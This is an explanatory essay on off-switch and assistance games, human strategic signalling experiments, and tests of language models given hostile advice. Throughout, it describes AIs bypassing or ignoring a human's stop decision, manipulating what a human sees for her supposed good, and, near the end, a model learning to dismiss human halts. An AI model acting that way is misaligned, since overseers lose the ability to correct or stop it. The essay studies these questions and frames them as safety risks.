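| Programmer | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | 2 |

In the best plan, the AI goes ahead if there are many bugs and otherwise waits, and an expert refuses when asked. This earns 1.83. If the AI can't tell "some" from "many", it goes ahead in both cases and waits only when there are few. When there are some bugs, it now bypasses an expert who would have refused, so the payoff falls to 1.67.

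### What waiting tells the human

Garber and colleagues interpret waiting as a form of communication. In the original file-deletion game, a human who knows the AI's plan can infer that the code is modern whenever the AI asks her. She would give the same answers without this inference, but in another of their examples she needs it.

We can retell that example with two coins. The human sees one and the AI sees the other. The action is worth 2 if the coins show different sides and −1 if they match. If the AI always waits, the human learns nothing about its coin from its request. Whatever her own coin shows, the action is worth 0.5 on average, so she allows it and they earn that average.

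They can earn 0.75 if the AI acts immediately on heads and waits for her permission on tails. She can then infer from a request that the AI has tails, which she couldn't do if it always waited. She allows the action if she has heads and refuses if she has tails.

Communication doesn't explain the examples with three versions and with bugs, where the best plans are the same even if the human draws no conclusion from being asked. In these examples, new information allows a better division of decisions, which may involve more waiting or less.

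### Letting them talk

If waiting is a substitute for talking, one remedy is to let the players talk. In the file-deletion game, the AI could tell the human which code it has. She would then know both the code and the version, so the AI could always defer to her and they would earn the maximum payoff of 2. They would also earn 2 if she told the AI which version she had, but then the AI would never need to defer. A designer who cares about the off switch should therefore care which player shares information with the other, even when the payoff is the same.

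Limited communication is less predictable. Garber and colleagues construct a game in which the AI observes one of three conditions. Two are rare and have very high stakes, and the third is common. The human has information of her own that also affects what the action is worth. If each rare condition has a 1% chance, the results are:

| Different messages the AI can send | Best payoff | How often the AI waits in a best plan |
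|---|---|---|
| 1, so it can tell her nothing | 7.5 | Always |
| 2 | 9.75 | 2% of the time |
| 3 | 10.25 | Always |

With two messages, the AI can tell her which rare condition it has seen. It has no message left for the common condition, so it acts alone there. A plan in which the AI always waits also earns 9.75, but acting alone in the common condition does better if the losses there are reduced by a quarter. With a third message, the AI can describe every condition, and the best plan is always to wait.

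Messages from the human can also make the AI wait more often. In another of the paper's games, letting her send the AI a single yes-or-no message raises the payoff from 1 to 1.3, and the AI waits 40% of the time instead of 20%. But if she could tell the AI everything she knows, it would never need to wait.

### A human who ignores what waiting means

These plans require the human to know the AI's plan and work out what each request implies. Even a computer may struggle to find the best plan, because the problem is NP-hard. Garber and colleagues therefore also study a human who answers from her own observation alone and infers nothing from the AI's request.

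Giving the AI more information still can't lower the payoff. Her answers don't depend on what the AI does, so the AI is in effect choosing alone, and Good's theorem applies. But giving her more information can lower it. The paper's example is abstract, so here it is with software versions, again all equally likely:

| Human's system | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Version 2 | 2 | −3 |
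| Version 3 | −4 | −4 |

Suppose first that she can tell only whether she has version 3. If she has it, she refuses. If she doesn't, the code is worth 0.25 on average, so she allows it. The AI waits with type A. With type B it switches itself off, because she would allow the code on versions 1 and 2, where it would lose 1 on average. They earn 1 in one of the six cases, 2 in another, and nothing in the rest, for an average of 0.5.

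Now suppose she learns which version she has. On version 2 the code is worth −0.5 on average, so she starts to refuse it. The AI then waits with both types of code, because she will allow them only on version 1, where both are worth 1. The average payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.33.

Her new refusals on version 2 block type A code worth 2. They add no protection against type B code, because the AI was already withholding it. If she understood that the AI would wait only with type A, she would allow the code on version 2, and they would earn 0.5 however much she knew about her version. So the information hurts only because she ignores what she could learn from the AI's choice.

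The players in this example have no hidden aims, and the human answers sincerely. But like the two friends choosing between the museum and the park, they need a good joint plan as well as a shared payoff.

The AI also waits twice as often after the change that lowers the payoff. Comparing the examples shows that the payoff and the AI's willingness to be switched off are separate quantities:

| Change | Shared payoff | How often the AI waits |
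|---|---|---|
| Human learns her full version number | 1 → 1.33 | 100% → 50% |
| AI learns the exact number of bugs | 1.67 → 1.83 | 33% → 67% |
| Human can send a yes-or-no message | 1 → 1.3 | 20% → 40% |
| Human who ignores the AI's choice learns her exact version | 0.5 → 0.33 | 50% → 100% |

A designer who judged these changes only by how often the AI waited would reject the first and accept the last, which is the opposite of what they would choose based only on the payoff. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise outside constructed examples.

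Garber and colleagues argue that an AI that bypasses people only when this serves them better can still be a concern, because the payoff in a model may not capture everything people want. Suppose that running legacy code on version 2.0 actually loses x instead of 1, and only the human knows this. The AI would still run legacy code immediately, and the human and the AI would earn (8 − x)/4 on average. If x were above 8, they would do better with an AI that always waited, because the human would refuse every time and they would earn 0.

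Nayebi uses an adapted version of this game to argue for putting deference first. In the file-deletion game, an AI that always waited would give up 0.75 if it couldn't describe the code to the human, but would earn the maximum of 2 if it could. So an AI that must defer has a greater need for a reliable way to tell people what it knows.

### Hiding things from the human for her own good

If more information can lead the human to worse decisions, an AI that shares her goal has a reason to keep it from her. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, ask when a helpful AI would do this. By their definition, an AI interferes with her observations if it could have left her better informed by taking a different action with the same practical effects.

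A helpful AI will often do the opposite and give the human more information. Suppose it installs software that a human needs for an experiment, and the installation works half the time. Running the experiment is worth 1 if the software works and −2 if it doesn't. If she can't see whether the installation worked, she won't run the experiment and will earn 0. The AI therefore turns on the error log, which raises the average payoff to 0.5. Earlier research found that an AI trained to win people's approval can have an incentive to hide such errors.

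Emmons and colleagues find three reasons for a helpful AI to interfere. One is to pass on something that only the AI knows. Suppose a human is choosing a version of a program from a list of six, and only the AI can see that just two will work with her other software. If she picks from the full list, she has a one-in-three chance of success. If the AI can't talk to her but can remove items from the list, it should remove the four that won't work.

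The AI gives her more information by removing exactly the items that won't work, whereas removing items at random would give her less. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for the AI's whole policy, which accounts for what she could infer if she knew that policy. They prove that there is always a best joint plan that avoids this kind of interference, which extends Good's theorem to teams whose members affect what the others see. The AI wouldn't need to remove items if it could send her unlimited messages, but in practice messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

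The AI might also interfere to find out what she wants. Suppose she is choosing between two computers that both rely on ordinary processors, and she slightly prefers one brand. The AI will later have to choose for her between an ordinary computer and one with graphics processors, a difference that matters much more to her. Without interference, the AI would learn only which brand she prefers. But if it makes one of the computers look like it has graphics processors, her choice will show which type of computer she prefers.

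She could give the AI the same information without interference by using a code, such as picking the first computer to mean "I prefer graphics processors", but few people would think of this. She could also just tell it. Emmons and colleagues prove that the players don't need interference if they can communicate freely in both directions. They point out that asking her before every decision would be tiresome. But one question would be enough here, and she might reasonably object if the AI falsified her screen instead of asking.

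The third reason is that she makes mistakes. Suppose she must choose between two settings for a command. One is worth 0 and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The full manual says which is better and by how much, while a short summary says only which is better. Assume she is noisily rational, as in the hotel example, with the difference she expects between the settings in place of U. A larger β again means poorer judgement:

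| What the AI shows her | Average payoff if β = 1 | Average payoff if β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | 3.93 | 2.39 |
| Full manual | 3.86 | 2.60 |

The paper works out the case where β is 1. With the summary, she always expects a difference of 4 and chooses wrongly only 2% of the time. With the manual, she chooses wrongly 27% of the time when the difference is only 1, so the summary is slightly better for her. But if β is 10, the manual is better, because learning that the difference is 7 makes her choose more carefully when it matters most. So the AI can't assume that she needs less information just because she makes mistakes; it has to know what kind of mistakes she makes.

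Emmons and colleagues also simulated a human choosing among five products. Each product's value was the sum of two numbers. The human could see the first number for every product, and the AI could see the second for some products. The AI could also hide products from her. When she chose almost at random, the AI did best by hiding four of the five, which made the choice for her. When she chose more carefully, hiding too many products wasted what she knew. Hiding products only did harm when the AI had no private information, and the more private information it had, the more it gained by hiding some. They didn't test any of this on real people.

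### Getting the human to listen

In the example where more information lowered the payoff, the AI responded to an inattentive human by waiting more often. Tong shows that an AI may instead stop asking. Tong's model builds on *The Oversight Game*, in which the AI can go ahead or ask, and the human can trust it or check.

When Tong's warehouse robot has sensed a failing shelf bracket, reaching for an item on that shelf is worth −840 on average to the operator, compared with 430 on a sound shelf. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard, so she values the action at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49. If she learns nothing from the robot's request, she will approve it. Asking also takes time worth 100, so the robot goes ahead without asking, and the load will probably fall.

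If the robot and the operator both understood that the robot asks only when it has sensed a hazard, the operator would stop it. The robot thinks there is a 50% chance that the operator would want to stop a hazardous action, so this understanding is worth 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 on average. The example depends partly on the robot being unable to cancel its own action, which the AI in the off-switch game can do.

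Repeated interaction may solve the problem. A hazardous attempt leads to a dropped item or a toppled stack 90% of the time, so the operator will soon learn to be suspicious, but only after an accident. Alternatively, the robot could ask even though she will ignore its first request. If she later understands that it asks only about hazards, she will take the next request seriously. Asking the first time is worth the time it takes if the robot expects enough future benefit.

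An AI can make the same mistake about a human's choices. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, a human and a robot take turns adding blocks to a structure, and only the human knows which of two shapes she wants. The shape she wants requires the next block to go at the side, while the other allows it to go at the side or on top. Suppose the robot assumes she acts as if she were working alone, and initially assigns probability b to the shape she wants. When she places a block at the side, that probability rises to at most 2b/(1 + b). If b is 0.3, it rises only to 0.46, so the robot still builds the wrong shape. She cannot prevent this if b is below one-third. A robot that expects her to choose her moves as signals can learn what she wants from a single block.

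Research on AI advice has found similar limits. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) proves that an AI's information can't make a person's decisions worse if she combines it correctly with her own. This guarantee fails if she combines them incorrectly, for example by counting the same evidence twice because both she and the AI have seen it. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) studies an algorithm that chooses which facts about a case to show someone. If she takes the facts at face value, simple methods of choosing them work almost as well as the best one. If she also considers why the algorithm chose them, the best method is more complicated and may confuse people who don't think that way.

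An AI could instead learn when to share information. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) proposes showing people information only when it is expected to improve their decisions by more than a set amount. On benchmark datasets, this worked better than showing everything or nothing. Results were more mixed in two studies with real users, where the method improved decisions more in some tasks than in others, possibly because people follow advice less when they haven't asked for it.

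## How people and AI models behave when signals are strategic

The theory assumes that people work out what each signal will gain them and that AIs interpret those signals correctly. Researchers can test the first assumption with the ultimatum game, whose rules resemble those of the off-switch game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about the money in that round would accept any offer above zero, but people tend to reject offers of less than about 30% of the total.

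### Turning down money to teach an AI

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, recruited 217 people online and analysed data from 213 of them. Each participant responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. Half the offers were labelled as coming from an AI and half as coming from another person. The researchers told 110 participants that their answers would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and told the other 103 nothing about training. The training group rejected more of the unfair offers ($1 to $3) than the other group did (p = 0.01), but did not reject more of the fair ones.

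These rejections could be strategic in the models' sense. Participants received 5% of what they earned in one randomly chosen round, and they knew this share would rise to 15% in the later session. If rejecting $3 led the AI to offer $5 in the later session, a participant would lose 15 cents and then gain 30 cents, counting only the rounds that paid out.

A second experiment, with 339 recruits, tested this explanation by adding a group whose answers would train an AI that only other people would meet. This group had nothing to gain from a fairer AI, but they rejected unfair offers about as often as people training an AI for themselves. Both groups rejected more unfair offers than the control group did (p < .001).

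Turning down $3 cost a participant only 15 cents if that round paid out, and less than a cent on average. Treiman and colleagues note that people accept unfair offers more often when the stakes are higher. Unlike the control group, the training groups also saw a picture of a webcam in every round, as a reminder that an AI was learning from them. People may act more fairly when they feel watched, so the picture could explain part of the difference.

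Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, found the same change of behaviour across five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 people. Participants could then play again knowing that their answers would not train an AI, and those who had trained one before kept up their new behaviour. If the same is true of off switches, an operator who gets used to refusing an AI's proposals in order to train it may keep refusing them after it has stopped learning.

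The motive was still unclear. Kool suggested in *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (Washington University in St. Louis) that participants may just have been "taking the easy way out" by following their natural tendency to reject unfair offers. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, tested this by having people train an AI to respond to offers rather than make them. The participants or other people would later make offers to this AI. Suppose a participant is offered $2 out of $10. Accepting would earn them $2 and teach the AI to accept low offers, so they could offer it $2 in the later session and keep $8. In three experiments, people rejected unfair offers even though accepting them would have earned more both at the time and later.

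So people change their answers when they know an AI is learning, but not always in the way that would earn them the most. An AI that treated every refusal as a calculated move would look for a hidden gain that may not exist. The person may instead be refusing because of a standard she applies even at her own expense, and that standard is worth knowing for an AI meant to serve her.

The ultimatum game is an imperfect model of an off switch because its two players compete for the money. Rejecting an offer stops the deal and also punishes the proposer. In the off-switch game, the human and the AI receive the same payoff, so the human has no reason to punish the AI.

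People may also treat an AI differently from another person. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants in five games, including an ultimatum game, made decisions that led to lower payoffs when they faced an AI than when they faced a person. Treiman and colleagues found no such difference in their 2023 experiments, perhaps because participants saw only an anonymous silhouette of their partner.

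### Steering a recommendation system

In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player to test whether people strategically choose the signals they send every day to the learning systems in music and video apps. They recruited 750 people and analysed data from 657. Each person listened to songs for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike or skip them. The player picked songs at random regardless of what people clicked, so differences between the groups came from the different things the researchers had told them.

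Half the participants expected personal recommendations at the end, while the other half thought the study was about the public's taste in music. Before the second session, some also learned that the player would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to how long they listened. Those told about likes and dislikes liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those told about listening time. People told nothing about the weighting were in between.

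Those who expected recommendations liked or disliked 3.6 more songs than those who didn't. They also skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds and spent less time on each song. They seem to have given up some enjoyment to show the player more of their taste, much as Alice made one paperclip and one staple to teach the robot. They also clicked more on controls such as "pause", although nobody had told them that the player recorded this, so a wish to please the researchers can't easily explain the whole effect.

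Cen and colleagues found no clear sign that learning how the player works matters more to people who expect recommendations, although it should if people tailor their clicks to get better recommendations. They suggest that people bring beliefs from other apps, where they assume that likes count most. The evidence that people signal more when they expect to benefit is therefore stronger than the evidence that they adapt each signal to a particular algorithm.

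The extra effort was also greater among people with more to gain. Those who used music apps more than once a week liked or disliked 4.7 more songs when they expected recommendations, compared with 1.5 more among less frequent users. Both participants over 35 and younger ones changed their behaviour.

Most of this behaviour would help a system that shares the user's goal, but some of it would mislead a system that takes clicks literally. In a survey, nearly half the participants said they behaved strategically on their own apps. Some ignored things they liked so that the app wouldn't recommend too many similar ones, much as Alice refused one good hotel to prevent ten bad bookings. Others used private browsing or kept separate accounts for different moods.

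Because the player never acted on the clicks, the experiment can't show whether strategic clicks lead to better recommendations than sincere ones. Clicking "like" also takes almost no effort, whereas stopping an AI usually interrupts something useful. People may therefore be less willing to stop an AI just to teach it.

### Senders who tell more of the truth than theory predicts

In laboratory tests of cheap talk, people can gain by misleading someone. In *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (Cai and Wang, 2003), a sender saw a secret number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9) and sent a message about it to a receiver, who then chose a number from 1 to 9. The receiver earned the most, 110 points, by matching the secret number. The sender wanted the choice to be higher than the secret number by some amount, called the bias, which both players knew. The main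 sessions had 92 participants, mostly students at the University of California, Los Angeles, and no two of them played each other more than once.

A receiver who ignores every message does best by always choosing 5, which earns an average of 71.59 points whatever the bias. An honest message that the receiver believed would therefore be worth 38.41. We can compare what receivers actually earned with what they would have earned by ignoring the messages:

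| Sender's bias | Correlation between number and message: theory | Correlation: observed | Receivers' average points | Gain from listening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 101.79 | 30.20 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 93.54 | 21.95 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 83.69 | 12.10 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.39 | 65.84 | −5.75 |

(A correlation of 1 means that the message tracks the number perfectly, and 0 means that the two are unrelated. The theory column describes the most informative equilibrium.)

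As Crawford and Sobel's theory predicts, senders revealed less when their bias was larger. But they revealed more than the theory allows at every bias except the smallest, where it predicts complete honesty. At a bias of 4, in the only equilibrium, the messages mean nothing and receivers ignore them. But the actual messages contained some truth, and receivers relied on them and earned less than they would have by ignoring them.

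The messages could have helped receivers, so they did not themselves cause the loss. When the message was "5", the secret number was 1 in 44% of cases and averaged 3.25. A receiver who knew this pattern could have earned about 80 points on average by choosing 3, compared with about 70 for choosing 5. The message was therefore worth about 10 points to that receiver.

Cai and Wang explain the results by differences in how sophisticated the participants were. Some senders told the truth, and others named the number they wanted the receiver to choose. Some receivers believed the message, and others subtracted the sender's bias from it. Subtracting works well when the sender exaggerates but badly when the sender is honest, and the reverse is true of believing. About three-quarters of the participants fitted one of these types or a more sophisticated version. They showed no clear improvement over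 as many as 31 rounds.

These receivers lost because they misjudged the messages, like a Red Rum bettor who believes a biased tipster. In Jamison and Karlan's auctions, bidders lost because their rivals reacted to what the bidders knew. An AI with a good model of people could avoid misjudging their messages, but understanding its rivals better would not by itself stop them from reacting to what it knows.

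Later experiments support the main findings. In *Cheap Talk Games*, Hsieh and Wang (2016) found that Taiwanese participants were also more honest than equilibrium theory predicts, although behaviour in a simpler game with three possible numbers was closer to equilibrium. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* reports that 25 years of experiments have consistently found that people reveal less as interests diverge, but that senders usually just add something to the true number. A receiver can therefore learn more than the theory predicts.

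But this honesty may not last. In Minozzi and Woon (2016), *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*, two senders competed to influence one receiver, who didn't know what either of them wanted. The senders exaggerated more over time, and communication broke down. An AI that serves several people whose biases it doesn't know is closer to this situation than to Cai and Wang's, where the receiver knew the bias of a single sender.

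A stop signal leaves less room for partial honesty, because Alice can't exaggerate a "no" by just a little. She could still be more honest than theory predicts by approving some bookings that she would rather avoid. In theory, if her bias is 10, she refuses every booking worth less than 10 to her employer, which makes her answer worth nothing to Rob. If she approved half of the bookings worth between 0 and 10 because she felt she ought to, her answer would be worth 0.25.

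Moral motives for honesty, such as the shame of telling a lie, may be weaker when people communicate with a machine. Cohn and colleagues (2022) found that people cheated more on a coin-tossing task when they reported to a machine than when they reported to a person. Blume, Lai and Lim, in a 2017 survey of cheap-talk experiments, focus on games that use money to control what the players want, and they acknowledge that this leaves out moral motives.

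### Language models that give advice

Language models also reveal more than theory predicts. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) put them in the sender's position in Crawford and Sobel's game and measured how much of the information about the true number their messages conveyed. Here are the results, with the bias in thousands of dollars as in the budget example:

| Sender's bias | Information conveyed in equilibrium | Information conveyed by the models |
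|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 99.6% |
| 1 | 53% | 96% |
| 4 | 33% | 91% |
| 8 | 22% | 85% |
| 12 | 18% | 82% |

(The averages leave out Llama, one of the models tested.)

Like many human senders, the models reported the true number plus their bias. A statistical program that had learned this pattern could subtract the bias and approximately recover the true number, so the models gained nothing by exaggerating. This is encouraging for people who rely on an AI's reports, provided they can learn how it exaggerates. But the receiver was a program fitted to the models' messages, so the result doesn't show whether a language model would correct for a person's bias the same way.

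### Language models that receive advice

*Information Bargaining* (2025) tested whether five models could reason about persuasion games like the one between the prosecutor and the judge. It used 87 versions of these games, 62 of which had known theoretical solutions. Only OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 matched those solutions closely enough to pass.

The paper then used these two models to study why the sender usually does so well. It argues that part of the sender's advantage comes from moving first. Suppose the judge could announce, before the prosecutor designs his investigation, that she would convict only on the results of a perfectly accurate one. The prosecutor would then do best to run one, since 30 convictions are better than none. The experiments supported this explanation, which likens persuasion to bargaining. But the paper had chosen the two models because they agreed with theory,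 so their later play is weak evidence of how models usually respond to biased information.

*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) gave models more realistic tasks and an adviser with hidden aims. The models had to find a safe download among real websites, choose the best deal among online listings that included a scam, or pick the code change that fixed a security flaw. The adviser, GPT-5, knew the right answer. In one condition it tried to help, and in the other it tried to lead the model away from the right answer or towards the worst one. The models knew only that the suggestions came from an external adviser.

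The six models were Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Opus 4.8. Without advice, each solved between 67% and 74% of the tasks on average. Helpful advice raised the average success rate by 19.9 percentage points, to 91.1%. Harmful advice lowered it by 40.6 points:

| Task | Number of versions | Average change with harmful advice |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a safe download | 4 | −50.0 points |
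| Choosing a listing | 10 | −46.1 points |
| Fixing a security flaw | 10 | −25.8 points |

DeepSeek V4 Flash lost an average of 48.3 points, the most of any model, and Gemini 3.6 Flash lost the least, an average of 27.8. Losses also varied by task. Claude Opus 4.8 lost 75 points in the download task, which had only four versions, but 10 points in the coding task. Models that did well without advice weren't reliably better at resisting harmful advice.

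The models could ignore the adviser, but Good's theorem applies only to agents that interpret advice correctly. Harmful advice lowered the models' success rate by about twice as much as helpful advice raised it, so advice would hurt them on average if more than about a third of their advisers were harmful.

Robinson and colleagues then asked the models to rate each suggested action from −1 (completely against the goal) to 1 (ideal) before seeing its result. On average, all six rated harmful suggestions negatively and helpful ones positively. So they could often tell good advice from bad when asked, but didn't use this ability well when they had to act. The researchers cite Wu and colleagues (2025), who found that models took other people's incentives into account in controlled tests but did so less well with realistic material such as online advertising.

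Robinson and colleagues propose a "vigilance harness", a program that uses a model's own ratings to decide when the model should listen to an adviser. It keeps a Bayesian estimate of the adviser's helpfulness and weighs this against how well the model would probably do alone. The harness helped the models recover the performance they had lost to harmful advice, while keeping much of the benefit of good advice.

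A similar filter for stop signals would be much riskier. It would let an AI ignore people it had learned to distrust, and Milli and colleagues' simulations show how an AI can come to distrust people for the wrong reasons. Trusting stop signals too much is also usually less dangerous than trusting advice too much, because a needless halt usually only delays a task, while harmful advice may lead a model to install a virus.

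The adviser in these experiments is also more hostile than most people who would use an off switch. It knows the right answer and wants the model to fail, while the warehouse operator only wants an easier shift. And a model may treat an operator's instruction to stop differently from a stranger's suggestion. The results show that leading models in 2026 could be poor at discounting biased information, but they don't show how those models would respond to a biased stop signal.

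### How to test a strategic stop signal

None of these experiments tests a strategic stop signal directly. A direct test would give people a reason to stop an AI for their own benefit and let the AI respond.

The warehouse example could be turned into such a test. Participants would play the operator for real money. At first, the AI would be a simple program that keeps plan A unless it sees a halt, in which case it moves to plan B. A lottery would decide in each round whether the AI could see a halt, and participants would know the odds but not the result. Some participants would earn money in proportion to the owner's profit, and others in proportion to the operator's own payoff. If they cared only about money, they should behave as follows:

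| What participants are paid for | AI has a 10% chance of seeing a halt | AI has a 90% chance of seeing a halt |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's profit | Never halt | Never halt |
| The operator's payoff | Never halt | Always halt |

As in the original example, an operator who is paid according to her own payoff gains from halting only if the AI has more than a two-thirds chance of seeing the halt. If these operators halted much more often when that chance was 90% than when it was 10%, and operators paid for profit didn't, that would be good evidence that people use halts to steer an AI. If they halted less often than predicted, they might be reluctant to misuse the switch, like the senders who told more of the truth than theory predicts. Halts in the other three conditions would suggest confusion or motives other than money.

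The experiment wouldn't need many people. If 20% of one group and 40% of another halted the AI in a given round, about 80 people per group would usually be enough to detect the difference. Treiman and colleagues had more than 100 per group.

A second stage would replace the program with a language model and add occasional floods that only the operator could see. Everyone would lose money if the vans went out during a flood, so even a selfish operator would sometimes have an honest reason to halt the AI. One version of the model would have to stop whenever she halted it, a second would be told of the halt and could decide whether to stop, and a third would never learn of it. Comparing the second version's profit with the third's would measure the value of the signal, and comparing it with the first's would measure the effect of having to obey. The most important result for safety would be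 how often the second version carried on through a flood because it had learned to dismiss selfish halts.
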